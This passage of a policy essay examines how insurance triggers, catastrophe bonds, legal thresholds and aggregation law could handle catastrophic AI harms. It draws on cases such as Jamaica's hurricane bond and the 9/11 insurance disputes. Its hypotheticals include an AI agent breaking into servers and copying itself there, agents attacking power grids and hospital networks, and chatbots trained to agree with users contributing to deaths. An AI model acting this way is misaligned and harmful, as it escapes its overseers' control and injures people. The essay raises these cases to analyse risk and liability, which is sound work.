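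The amount of resources an AI controls without authorization comes closest to measuring loss of control. A reader of AI Frontiers asked what it would mean for an AI to control resources held in a human's name, and what would happen if it tricked a human into helping or a human helped willingly. The amount can also mislead. An agent that orders $2 million of computing by mistake is probably less worrying than one that breaks into $20,000 of servers and copies itself there. The trigger would need to depend on how the agent got the resources, which takes an investigation to establish.

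For some disasters, it may be easier to measure the harm and leave AI out of the parameter. A bond for the Grid case could pay only if a million customers lost power for 24 hours, which utilities can confirm almost immediately, and investigators found that an AI agent carried out the attack. Escrow would suit this trigger because the money could be set aside once the first condition was met, while investigators worked on the second.

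### Limits that apply before any harm

Laws already use one AI parameter that needs no disaster. The 10^26 operations in the definition of a frontier model can be estimated before training starts, using a common approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of text fragments

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion fragments would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold. Developers know these numbers, and outsiders can sometimes estimate the number of operations from the chips and time used. But the calculation measures the computing used to train a model, not what the model can do. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold may become as dangerous as an older one above it. Compute thresholds are therefore better for choosing which models to examine than for deciding which ones to stop.

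In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure closer to ability. He wanted companies to agree on limits using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

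To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model real text and records the probability it gave to each fragment that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and:

perplexity = e^loss

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematics problems once it reached about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity, the number of equally likely fragments that would leave a model just as uncertain, fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under a plan from Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, companies would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behavior reached a specific milestone.

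Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected on 4 December that each company tests on its own code, so their scores are not comparable. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. The Rupture Brief gives his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference came from later training, which perplexity does not measure. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, and that this might be more dangerous.

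A developer could also manipulate the score without changing the model's ability. Suppose the negative logarithms for a passage of code add up to 100. The loss is 1.0 if the developer's software divides the passage into 100 fragments, but 0.8 if it uses 125 fragments and the total stays the same. Using fewer fragments would raise the loss, making a model look weaker and keeping it under a limit. Outside testers could prevent this by scoring every model on the same secret text and dividing by the number of characters instead of fragments.

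That would make the scores comparable, but would not address Kaplan's point about later training. Perplexity could still serve as an early warning, since companies can measure it before that training begins. A limit meant to stop dangerous models would also have to include tests of what the finished model can do.

### Damages after a near miss

Weil has proposed that courts also act before a catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argued that ordinary damages cannot deter the worst disasters, because no developer could pay for them and there might be no working court to order payment. He therefore proposed that courts award punitive damages when an AI causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have been much worse.

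Suppose an AI agent attacks a hospital network and causes $10 million of damage before engineers stop it. If one in every 100 such attacks would cause a $50 billion disaster that nobody could pay for, the developer would owe a hundredth of that cost, or $500 million, for each near miss. The developer would then face the expected cost of the disaster while still solvent.

One objection to Weil's approach is that nobody knows whether the right figure is one in 100 or one in 1,000, and a jury would have little evidence for choosing between them. Using one in 1,000 would reduce the damages to $50 million. The approach would also require a change in the law, since US courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behavior. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. The $500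 million award would be 50 times the ordinary damages, though the Court has also allowed judges to consider the harm the conduct could have caused.

Large damages for near misses would also give developers a strong reason to hide them, so the approach would need reporting duties and whistleblower protection. It would also work only when someone has suffered enough harm to sue. In the lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini sent a man to stage an accident near Miami's airport, the man's death gives his family a claim. If he had gone home unharmed, the danger to everyone else would have been the same, but there might have been no case.

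## When the trigger and the harm disagree

Basis risk is the mismatch between a trigger and the harm it stands for. In a miss, a disaster strikes without meeting the trigger, so victims go unpaid. In a false alarm, an event meets the trigger but does little or no harm, and investors still lose money. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025), in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, call these errors false negatives and false positives.

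### Why rare disasters produce false alarms

Let H stand for harm occurring in a given year and T for the trigger paying in that year. Two conditional probabilities describe basis risk, with the vertical bar meaning "given that":

share of harms that go unpaid = P(no T | H)

share of payments that follow no harm = P(no H | T)

Suppose harm has a 2% chance of occurring each year. The trigger pays in 70% of harmful years and in 1% of harmless ones, so 30% of harms go unpaid. The share of false payments takes one more step:

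payments after harm = 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.0140

payments without harm = 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098

P(no H | T) = 0.0098 ÷ (0.0140 + 0.0098) = 0.0098 ÷ 0.0238 ≈ 41%

The trigger errs in only 1% of harmless years, but it causes many false payments because there are 49 harmless years for every harmful one. If the harm were rarer, a larger share of payments would be false, even with the same trigger.

| Yearly chance of harm | Harms that go unpaid | Payments that follow no harm |
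|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 11% |
| 2% | 30% | 41% |
| 0.2% | 30% | 88% |

False payments raise the price of cover because investors charge for every chance of losing their money. In the 2% example, they would charge for a 2.38% yearly chance of payout, which is higher than the chance of harm, and the buyer would still go unpaid in three disasters out of ten.

### Jamaica's bond and two hurricanes

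The $150 million catastrophe bond that the World Bank issued for Jamaica in 2024 covered four hurricane seasons. It divided the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own threshold for a storm's central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. If a storm's pressure was at or below the threshold when it crossed a box, the bond would pay out between 30% and 100% of the money, depending on the pressure. The bond cost Jamaica about $10.5 million a year, or $42 million over its life, according to *World Bank should course-correct for more flexible CAT bond trigger conditions* (Ahmed and Rambarran, 2024).

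Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica on 3 July 2024. An early analysis, Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, put its pressure at 959 to 965 millibars. The bond paid nothing because the two boxes the storm crossed required pressures of 950 and 940 or lower. A slightly different track might have triggered a payout of at least $45 million, because a neighbouring box had a threshold of 960. A Moody's researcher quoted in Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond, delivering a big win* (2024) thought the storm had missed the trigger by only one or two millibars, which seems inconsistent with Artemis' figures.

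Jamaica Observer's *Hurricane Beryl blows July-Sept growth* (2024) put the damage at 32.2 billion Jamaican dollars (roughly US$200 million), or 1.1% of GDP. Ahmed and Rambarran, writing for a group of climate-vulnerable countries, argued that the rigid conditions protected investors and left Jamaica exposed. They wanted the World Bank to combine measurements with judgments, such as a declared state of emergency. World Bank officials told Fortune that a bond that paid more often would cost more, and one of them, Michael Bennett, said the parameter was the main term of the bond rather than fine print.

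Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection offered a better defence in Artemis' *Jamaica’s disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout*. The bond was meant for losses expected about once in 42 years. Beryl was Jamaica's fifth most damaging storm in 25 years, which suggests a loss of that size about every five years, though Meenan cautioned that 25 years is too short a record for an accurate estimate. Jamaica also had enough other money available to cover the damage, including a $207 million credit line it apparently never used. On this view, Beryl was not a case of basis risk.

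Meenan is probably right about what the bond was for. It should have paid out after Beryl if it was meant to cover any storm that badly damages Jamaica, but not if it was meant to cover a once-in-42-years loss. Nobody can calculate how often a bond fails to pay when it should until the buyer has defined the harm as carefully as the trigger.

Hurricane Melissa, which made landfall on 28 October 2025, was a disaster by either definition. The calculation agent for Jamaica's catastrophe bond confirmed the full $150 million payout nine days later, according to World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). On 19 November, the World Bank (2025) gave the first official estimate of the physical damage, $8.8 billion. Jamaica's planning institute later put the total cost at $12.2 billion, or 56.7% of GDP, as Jamaica Observer (2026) reported. The bond covered about 1.2% of that cost. Regional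 insurance added nearly $92 million, according to World Bank's *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane* (2025). A trigger can work perfectly and still leave nearly all of the loss uncovered, because it determines only whether the bond pays out.

The replacement bond of May 2026 is weak evidence against the claim that looser triggers cost more. It has a 3.86% yearly chance of paying something, compared with 2.34% for the 2024 bond, yet investors accepted a slightly lower margin of 6.75%, down from 7% (World Bank, 2024). The evidence is weak because Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2026* notes that a different firm modelled the new bond, and market prices may also have changed between the two sales.

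### The pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged $105 million of similar contracts, called swaps, with insurers. Donors paid the premiums, and the money was for the world's poorest countries. World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists what COVID-19 had to do before they would pay:

- reach at least 250 cases on a rolling count;
- kill at least 250 people in countries eligible for World Bank lending;
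- last at least 12 weeks;
- have laboratory confirmation for more than 20% of cases;
- kill at least 20 people in each of two or more countries;
- grow exponentially in the eligible countries.

The outbreak reached the 12-week mark on 23 March 2020. A week later the world had more than 735,000 reported cases and nearly 35,000 deaths, but the bonds had still not paid, a delay that Euromoney's *Coronavirus* criticized. According to Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank’s pandemic*, the calculation agent, AIR Worldwide, found on 9 April that growth in the eligible countries had not been exponential. AIR reversed that result in its next report, confirming on 17 April that COVID-19 had met every condition and that the growth condition had first been met on 31 March.

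The payout was $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus. According to Artemis' *World Bank pandemic bonds & swaps triggered, will pay out $195.84m*, this came from all $150 million of the riskier class of bonds and swaps and a sixth of the $275 million in the safer class. The World Bank divided the money among 64 countries on 27 April and finished transferring it by 30 September.

Critics mainly objected to the delay. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, calculated that the conditions made any payment impossible for more than 14 weeks. It cited World Health Organization estimates that an effective response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. While the poorest countries waited for the money, their reported COVID-19 cases rose from 4,653 when the outbreak met the last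 condition to 35,195 by 24 April, according to the World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020).

The bonds had already paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. A payout required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and Uganda had four. Madhav and colleagues reply that the facility was designed for epidemics that crossed borders, so the argument should have been about that choice rather than the trigger's details. The dispute over Beryl was similar.

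Defenders of the COVID-19 payout point out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the outbreak met the conditions for it. The money arguably came early for the people the bonds were meant to help. Donors also got back almost twice the $107.2 million they had paid in premiums.

The case count is a weak defence, because countries with few laboratories confirm few cases. Meenan notes in *The future of pandemic financing* that 59 of the poorest countries had reported infections by then. The return on premiums shows only that a pandemic happened during the three years of cover. Meenan adds that if reported cases had followed a slightly different path, the growth condition could have blocked the payment entirely.

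Counted simply, COVID-19 was a success, since harm occurred and the bonds paid. A miss rate for emergency money should include a deadline:

P(no payment within 30 days | H)

By that measure the pandemic bonds were certain to fail, because their own terms ruled out payment for the first 12 weeks.

### Misses and false alarms in law

A legal threshold, such as California's for computing power, is also a proxy, usually for danger to society, so it produces misses and false alarms. Legislators cannot avoid both errors, but they can choose which to risk more often, and that choice should depend on what happens when the trigger is met.

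Let p be the chance that the danger is real, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the cost of ignoring a real danger. If acting prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, or:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose an unnecessary incident report costs $20,000 of staff time, while a missing report deprives the state of a warning worth $20 million. Reporting is worthwhile if the chance of real danger is above 0.1%. Now suppose a needless shutdown costs a model's users $500 million, while failing to shut the model down allows the $4 billion loss in the Grid case. A shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance of real danger is above about 11%. These figures are invented, and counting the 70 deaths would lower the 11%, but the gap is wide enough that one threshold is unlikely to suit both a report and a shutdown.

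Unlike a preventive measure, a payment triggered when no harm has occurred moves money from investors to the buyer without destroying it. The two sides can therefore agree on almost any rate of false payments and adjust the price to match.

How rare the danger is matters as much for a risk test as for a bond. If an evaluation flags 70% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones, and one model in 1,000 is dangerous, about 93% of the flagged models would be safe. A flag would then be a poor basis for an automatic shutdown but a reasonable one for ordering further tests.

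The consequence attached to a trigger can also change how often the trigger fails. Madhav and colleagues mention South Africa, which suffered for being the first country to detect and report the omicron variant of COVID-19. They suggest that agreeing in advance on when to close borders could prevent such reactions. If reporting an incident automatically led to a shutdown, AI developers would have a reason to hide incidents, as they would if near misses led to large damages, and more incidents would fail to set off the trigger.

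### Outages and silent errors

Suppose an AI provider goes offline for 26 hours over a holiday weekend. Most of its customers switch to a rival model, and together they lose $5 million. A $100 million bond with a 24-hour outage trigger would pay in full. It would pay nothing for the $1.2 billion lost in the Update case, because the faulty model stays online throughout.

Such misses would be worse if they affected many insurers at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* describes dependence on a few foundation models as the clearest new problem for insurers. If 100 insurers had bought outage bonds and a widely used model began to make silent errors, all 100 bonds could fail to pay in the same week.

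Insurers have some experience with silent errors. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has insured against model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real-world data diverge from a model's training data. A bond could use measured accuracy as its parameter. This would be easiest for a company that eventually learns whether the model was right, such as a bank that finds out which borrowers default. It would be much harder for 400,000 businesses that use one model for different jobs and rarely check the results.

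### No history to test against

Designers normally test a draft trigger on past disasters, and then on thousands of simulated ones. Even Jamaica's record is short for this purpose. Ahmed and Rambarran count 23 hurricanes between 1950 and 2023, but modellers can use physics to simulate more. AI has no past catastrophes to test a trigger on, and no comparable physics for simulating them.

Waiting for enough data to measure how often the trigger catches catastrophes would take far too long. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it would take about 1,000 years to accumulate 20 of them. Even then, an estimate that the trigger catches 70% of them would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The yearly chance is also hard to estimate from a short quiet period. Four years without a catastrophe are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance as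 high as 53%.

Smaller AI incidents are an imperfect substitute because developers replace their models within months, and both users and attackers change their behavior. Similarly, the Center for Global Development says pandemics are harder to model than storms partly because their effects depend on what people do. Even a long record doesn't guarantee good estimates. According to the London School of Economics, a leading modelling firm's 2011 update roughly tripled the average risk estimate for catastrophe bonds.

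Designers can still run a trigger through invented scenarios, as You recommends, to show buyers where payment and loss might diverge. For an AI bond, this would quickly show that an outage trigger would miss silent errors, but not how often those errors happen.

### Remedies

Graded payments reduce the difference in payout between outages just below and just above a threshold. With a single 24-hour threshold, a $100 million bond pays nothing for a 23-hour outage and the full amount for a 25-hour one. If payment instead rises steadily from zero at 12 hours to the full amount at 36, the same outages pay $46 million and $54 million. Jamaica's scale started at 30%, so the payout still jumped by $45 million at the threshold. Grading doesn't help when the parameter has little to do with the harm, so a bond based on outage hours pays nothing for a silent error that causes no outage.

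Adding a second condition to the trigger can reduce misses or false alarms, but not both. The table uses the earlier example with a 2% chance of harm and adds a second condition that is as accurate as the first and independent of it.

| Rule | Harms that go unpaid | Payments that follow no harm |
|---|---|---|
| One condition | 30% | 41% |
| Both conditions required | 51% | 1% |
| Either condition enough | 9% | 52% |

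Requiring both conditions to be met would suit a forced shutdown, where false alarms are expensive, and accepting either one would suit a duty to report. An AI bond might pay out after either a long outage or a measured drop in accuracy, which would cover some silent errors at a higher price. The two conditions would often be right or wrong together, so the changes would be smaller than those in the table.

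A trigger with many conditions can miss a real disaster. Meenan counts seven conditions in the pandemic bonds and warns that each is another possible point of failure. If a real disaster had a 95% chance of meeting each of seven independent conditions, it would meet all seven only about 70% of the time.

A top-up for actual loss deals with silent errors most directly. If an outage triggers an immediate payment of $50 million and adjusters later find that the buyer lost $80 million, the top-up pays the remaining $30 million. If a silent error costs the buyer $80 million without any outage, the top-up pays the full amount, but later. Investors would charge for the wait, as they would with escrow.

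The top-up also brings back the paperwork that parametric triggers avoid. In the Update case, checking 400,000 claims at $300 each would cost $120 million, a tenth of the loss. Adjusters could instead check a random sample of 2,000 businesses for $600,000 and pay every affected business the average loss for its size and industry. Most would get close to what they lost, though some would get too much or too little.

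A reserve that a committee can spend at its discretion is simpler. The World Bank's pandemic facility had one, and it released $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the Congo, including the one for which the bonds paid nothing. Madhav and colleagues recommend written rules for such funds, so that countries can predict when they will receive help. They know of no comparable way in epidemic finance to recover money paid out on a false alarm, though they suggest that unspent payouts could go into the reserve.

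## What counts as a single incident

An insurer might collect $180 million from its reinsurers or nothing for the same AI claims, depending on how many events they count as. California's SB 53 raises a similar problem because it counts only deaths and losses from "a single incident". Courts have spent decades deciding where one event ends and the next begins, mostly in disputes over hijackings, riots, negligent professionals and, more recently, COVID-19.

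### Why the number of events matters

Suppose an insurer faces 500 AI claims of $400,000 each, or $200 million in all. Its reinsurers pay up to $90 million of each event's loss above the first $10 million, with a fresh limit for every event. If the claims form n equal events, then in millions of dollars:

payment for each event = (200 ÷ n) − 10, but never less than 0 or more than 90

| Number of events | Loss in each | Reinsurers pay | Insurer bears |
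|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | $90 million | $110 million |
| 2 | $100 million | $180 million | $20 million |
| 5 | $40 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| 20 | $10 million | Nothing | $200 million |
| 500 | $400,000 | Nothing | $200 million |

The insurer recovers the most from its reinsurers if the losses count as two events. If they count as one, the insurer exhausts its reinsurance limit, and if they count as 20 or more, no event costs enough for the reinsurers to owe anything.

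An aggregation clause in a contract determines which losses count together. Oliver William's *Reinsurance and the Law of Aggregation* describes such clauses as impartial, since neither side can usually predict whom a clause will favour. English courts generally refuse to add losses together if the contract has no such clause.

### Event or cause

Aggregation clauses usually group losses by "event" (or "occurrence", which English courts treat as nearly the same) or by "originating cause". The leading case on the difference is the House of Lords' *Axa Reinsurance (UK) Plc v Field* (1996). According to Mondaq's *Aggregation in reinsurance*, the original professional liability policy in that dispute grouped occurrences "arising from one originating cause", while the reinsurance grouped losses "arising out of one event".

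Lord Mustill held that an event is different from a cause. An event, he said, happens at a particular time, in a particular place and in a particular way. A cause can be much broader, such as a state of affairs that lasts for years or a failure to act.

Such a mismatch can leave an insurer without reinsurance. Suppose a software company faces 50 claims of $400,000 each that share an originating cause but arise from 50 separate events. Its insurer must treat them as one $20 million loss and subtract only one deductible. The reinsurers can treat them as 50 losses, each far below $10 million, and pay nothing. Lord Mustill advised anyone who wanted the two contracts to work the same way to use the same clause in both.

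Ignorance and poor supervision are typical examples of causes that are not events. *Caudle v Sharp* concerned an underwriter, Mr Outhwaite, who took on 32 asbestos reinsurance contracts without properly assessing the risk. The Court of Appeal decided that his continuing ignorance was not an event, according to the case summary *Caudle and Others v Sharp; Grove v Sharp*. Signing a contract could be an event, but then there would be 32 events, one for each contract.

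"Cause" is a much broader term than "event". Over 18 months, thieves and vandals, probably acting independently, damaged cranes stored at the Port of Sunderland. The law firm CMS's *Reinsurance* explains that each theft would have been a separate event, but the contracts referred to "one source or original cause", which the Court of Appeal found in the port's failure to protect the goods. In another case, a judge explained that an event is what happened and a cause is why it happened. He grouped an insurance company's mis-sold pensions under one cause, the company's failure to train its sales staff properly.

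Even an originating cause must have some link to the losses, but William finds that the courts have given little guidance on how remote it can be. One commentator has suggested that New Zealand's susceptibility to earthquakes could qualify. By the same reasoning, a reinsurer might argue that language models' tendency to make things up is the originating cause of every false answer they give, so the losses across an insurer's entire AI business would count as a single loss.

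### The four unities

English courts often decide whether losses form one event by looking at four "unities": cause, place, time and the intentions of the people responsible. The test comes from an arbitration over aircraft that Palestinian militants hijacked in 1970. The hijackers blew up one plane in Cairo and three more at Dawson's Field, a desert airstrip in Jordan. The arbitrator, Michael Kerr, imagined an informed observer at the airstrip and concluded that the destruction of the three planes there was one occurrence, because they stood close together and exploded within minutes of each other as the result of a single decision.

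Whether losses count as one incident can depend on the observer's position. Kerr gave the example of a submarine attack on a convoy, in which each ship's crew would see its own sinking as a separate occurrence but an admiral at headquarters might see only one. Later judges have therefore considered the question from the insured's position.

On that basis, a judge treated Iraq's seizure of 15 Kuwait Airways planes in 1990 as one occurrence, even though the Iraqis took weeks to fly them all out. The group did not include a British Airways plane that the Iraqis left at the same airport, which was badly damaged later, apparently by coalition fire. In another case, rioters damaged 22 supermarkets across Indonesia over two days, and the Court of Appeal found more than one occurrence because the shops were far apart.

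William argues that the unities are too vague to predict results. One court found separate events when a railway operator imposed a series of emergency speed limits over 36 months. Another accepted that a company's installation of asbestos at many sites over a year was one event. He adds that the test does not specify whether the harmful acts or the resulting losses must be close together. A cyberattack launched from one room in Britain could cause losses across China for weeks, so whether it counted as one event would depend on whether the judge examined the attack or the losses.

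AI makes it even harder to decide what counts as a single incident. Trout and colleagues observe that tests based on time and physical proximity work poorly for digital perils. Copies of one model can run in dozens of data centres at once, so location means little. A test based on intention may not help either, because nobody intends a software fault.

### How American courts count

American courts use three main tests to count occurrences under an insurance policy, and the choice of test depends on the state and the policy's wording. Under the cause test, which is the most common, courts count the causes of the harm, so one defect can be one occurrence however many people it hurts. Under the effect test, they count the injuries or losses. Under the event test, they count the events that most directly led to the injuries.

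New York courts apply a version of the event test, considering how close the incidents were in time and place and whether they formed an unbroken chain. In *Hartford v Wesolowski* (1973), the state's highest court found one occurrence when a car struck an oncoming vehicle and then immediately hit a second. In *Appalachian Insurance v General Electric* (2007), it treated each person's asbestos exposure as a separate occurrence, although the huge number of claims against the company were based on the same alleged failure to warn.

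In the Update case, where a faulty model update costs 400,000 businesses $3,000 each, the cause test would probably produce one occurrence and the effect test 400,000. The event test could produce either result. The update reached everyone from one source within nine days, which favours one occurrence, but the General Electric ruling suggests each business's encounter with the fault could be a separate occurrence.

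### The World Trade Center

The largest dispute over whether an attack was one event or two followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Larry Silverstein's companies had recently leased the World Trade Center and arranged about $3.5 billion of property insurance per occurrence. If the attacks counted as two occurrences, the companies would have been entitled to claim up to about $7 billion.

Most of the insurers had not issued final policies by the day of the attacks, so the courts first had to decide which draft wording applied to each insurer. One form defined an occurrence as losses "attributable directly or indirectly to one cause" or to one series of similar causes. In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that the attacks were one occurrence under this definition. Another form left the word undefined, and in 2004 a jury found two occurrences for nine insurers bound by it. The number of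 occurrences therefore depended on the contract wording, even though the two crashes were the same. In 2007 insurers settled the remaining litigation for $2 billion, according to the law firm BLG (2007).

An English tribunal reached the answer of two under different contracts, which covered the liability of airlines and airport security firms. The judge upheld its decision in the Commercial Court's *Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance Company Ltd v Heraldglen Ltd & Ors* (2013). The tribunal had applied the four unities as follows:

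- **Intention:** al-Qaeda had coordinated the hijackings, but a conspiracy is not itself an event.
- **Cause:** there were two successful hijackings of two planes.
- **Time:** the relevant period ran from passenger check-in to the collapse of each tower, and the two sequences were independent.
- **Place:** the towers belonged to one complex but were separate buildings that did not stand or fall together.

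The period the tribunal chose to examine affected its finding about time. The planes hit the towers only 17 minutes apart, and William thinks a tribunal that had looked only at the impacts could arguably have found unity. The judge had to decide only whether the tribunal had made an error of law, not whether he would have found two events himself. He found no error.

A third dispute concerned later claims for respiratory illness. HSF Kramer's *WTC and aggregation* (2016) reports that the reinsurer blamed a failure to provide proper equipment and training, which it called a continuing state of affairs, and argued that the attacks were too remote from the illnesses. The arbitrators decided by two to one to group the claims as losses from the attacks, and the court upheld their decision. Harm that appears long after a disaster can therefore count as part of the same event.

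### Pubs, nurseries and cancelled conferences

After COVID-19, English judges had to decide what counted as a single event within a disaster that developed over months. In *Stonegate* (2022), a company with 760 pubs claimed for lost business, and its insurers wanted to group the losses under a single limit of £2.5 million. Mr Justice Butcher ruled that the government's decision on 16 March 2020 to advise people to avoid pubs was one occurrence, and its instruction on 20 March that pubs must close was another. He refused to merge all the measures taken between 16 and 26 March, because they grew more severe and each was important in its own right. In a case about the bakery chain Greggs, he added that extending or relaxing a restriction did not create a new occurrence.

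In *UnipolSai v Covéa* (2024), the Court of Appeal accepted that the outbreak of COVID-19 in the UK was a catastrophe under a reinsurance contract. It rejected the argument that a catastrophe must be sudden or violent. An AI disaster that spreads gradually might therefore qualify more easily as a "catastrophe" than as an "event".

The most recent ruling is the Commercial Court's April 2026 decision in *WRBC Corporate Member Limited v AXA XL Syndicate Limited & Ors*. The insurer WRBC had paid 174 claims for cancelled conferences and other gatherings in England and six US states. Its reinsurance covered losses "arising out of one event" above $1 million. WRBC grouped the claims by jurisdiction into seven losses and claimed about $177 million. The reinsurers argued that each cancelled conference was a separate "event". Only 40 of the 174 losses exceeded $1 million, so by their calculation they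 owed about $40 million.

Mr Justice Waksman agreed with WRBC that the "event" was whatever caused the cancellations, such as a state's order banning large gatherings. Neither side argued that the pandemic itself was the event. He rejected claims for gatherings that organisers cancelled before the authorities took any measure, or when there was only a declared state of emergency. The law firm HFW's *High Court considers meaning of 'event' in contingency excess of loss reinsurance* reports that he allowed the vast majority of the claims and grouped most of them with others from the same jurisdiction. HFW notes that an appeal has been filed.

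These rulings suggest that a decision to shut down a model may be easier to treat as an event than the danger that prompted it. Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers in June 2026 to comply with a government order, and a court could probably have grouped the customers' resulting losses. A business that had stopped using the models a week earlier out of concern would resemble an organiser who cancelled before any ban.

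### "Single incident" in the AI laws

SB 53 does not define "single incident", and New York and Illinois copied the phrase into their laws. No official guidance or court ruling appears to explain it. Insurance cases would not bind a judge interpreting these laws, but they show which arguments lawyers would probably make.

The drafting history of SB 53 supports a narrow reading of "single incident". Legislators dropped the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from an earlier draft, so a judge could infer that they meant to exclude a campaign of linked attacks. The law's conduct list also ties the incident to what the model does, not to a developer's mistake in training it.

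The best argument for a broader reading is the law's purpose. A developer asked to plan for catastrophes should not be able to ignore one just because it would unfold in several steps. SB 53 also uses "incident" loosely elsewhere. A "critical safety incident" can be the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, either of which might continue for weeks.

Suppose an AI agent attacks two power grids 17 minutes apart and 30 people die in each blackout. If this is one incident, the 60 deaths exceed California's threshold of 50. If a judge followed the tribunal's reasoning about the Twin Towers, there would be two incidents with 30 deaths each, and neither would exceed the threshold. The original Grid case is much easier because one agent attacks one grid over three days.

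"Incident" is also not an established insurance term like "event", and courts can read even familiar words in unexpected ways. In 1891 the English Court of Appeal considered a policy that limited cover for "any one accident". A tram had overturned and injured 40 people, and the court counted 40 accidents. Nobody is likely to read SB 53 that way, since no incident could then involve more than 50 people. But legislators could easily define the term in a sentence, for example by treating harm from repeated acts by the same model in pursuit of the same goal as one incident.

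In a risk test, this ambiguity gives the developer some choice in how to read the phrase. A developer that reads it narrowly could leave a slow series of attacks out of its safety framework, even if it expected them to kill hundreds of people in total.

### The Update case

Lawyers could choose at least four units for counting the events in the Update case. The table assumes that 2,000 applications, such as accounting or booking tools, use the faulty model, and that each has 200 business customers.

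| Unit | Number | Loss in each | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 1 | $1.2 billion | It explains every loss | It is harmless until release and may have no clear date |
| Release of the update | 1 | $1.2 billion | It is one act at a known time | Customers may receive the update on different days |
| Application | 2,000 | $600,000 | Each application's maker decided how to test and use the model | All the applications fail because of the same fault |
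| Individual loss | 400,000 | $3,000 | Losses are easy to observe | Nothing is left to group |

The training error would almost certainly qualify as an originating cause, but it is a weak candidate for an event. Like Mr Outhwaite's ignorance, which did no harm until he signed a contract, the error did no harm until the model was released. If engineers unknowingly trained the model on bad data for six weeks, a court might call this a state of affairs. If one engineer loaded the wrong file on a particular afternoon, the error would look more like an event, though it would still be further from the losses than the release.

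The release is the best candidate for the single event, because it happened at a particular time and in a particular way, and every loss followed from it. Counting each wrong answer to a customer as a separate event, which would give at least 400,000 events, seems too strict. The argument for doing so is that Mr Outhwaite's ignorance produced 32 separate acts, and a faulty model similarly acts anew with each wrong answer. But Mr Outhwaite had a chance to stop and think before he underwrote each contract, while the model had the same fault throughout.

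Developers often release software in stages, which complicates the count. Suppose the update reached North America on Monday, Europe on Wednesday and Asia on Friday, and cost businesses in each region $400 million. A court that counted the three releases as three events would find none above $1 billion. The Greggs ruling gives a reason to count them as one, because an informed observer might not treat the later releases as separate if they only extended the first and changed nothing important. But each release also exposed new customers to the fault, whereas extending a lockdown only prolonged restrictions that already applied.

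### The Hidden flaw and Chatbot cases

Suppose the unrelated criminals in the Hidden flaw case carry out 5,000 attacks on programs with the same AI-written weakness. The average loss is $500,000 per attack, for a total of $2.5 billion. Under an "event" clause, each attack would probably count separately, because the criminals act at different times, in different places, and for their own reasons. The reinsurers in the earlier example would pay nothing, since no single attack causes a loss close to $10 million.

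An "originating cause" clause could group the attacks because they all exploited the same flaw in the coding agents. Such a clause grouped the thefts at the Port of Sunderland, where the common cause was the port's poor security. But the port controlled its own site, while thousands of companies separately chose to use the agents and decided whether to check their code. A reinsurer could therefore argue that each company's failure to check was a separate cause.

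A clause that groups "related" matters might not work either. In *AIG v Woodman* (2017), 214 investors lost money in two holiday developments after the same solicitors made similar mistakes. The UK Supreme Court grouped the losses within each development but not across the two, because the developments had different sites and investors. William cites a barrister's similar example, in which engineers reuse one flawed design for several clients. The losses might share a cause, but the shared design alone would not make the clients' contracts related. Companies that receive the same flawed code from an AI agent are in much the same position.

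The Chatbot case is harder still because the deaths occur in different homes throughout the year, after different conversations, and so lack unity of time and place. Under an event clause, each death would count as a separate event.

The 100 million users' claims would have the best chance of being grouped if they shared an originating cause, such as a training method that rewarded chatbots for agreeing with users. A dispute between the hospital company Spire and its insurer RSA gives this some support. Patients had sued over one surgeon's misconduct, and the first judge divided their claims into groups with different causes. The law firm Browne Jacobson says the Court of Appeal unanimously overruled him because he had not searched widely enough for a factor uniting the claims. But those patients had all seen the same surgeon. If the 100 million users talk to chatbots from several companies,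 a court would probably need to find at least one cause per company.

Grouping would also achieve little, because an aggregation clause adds together losses that someone has already established, and nobody can identify the 60 victims.

### Naming the shared factor in the contract

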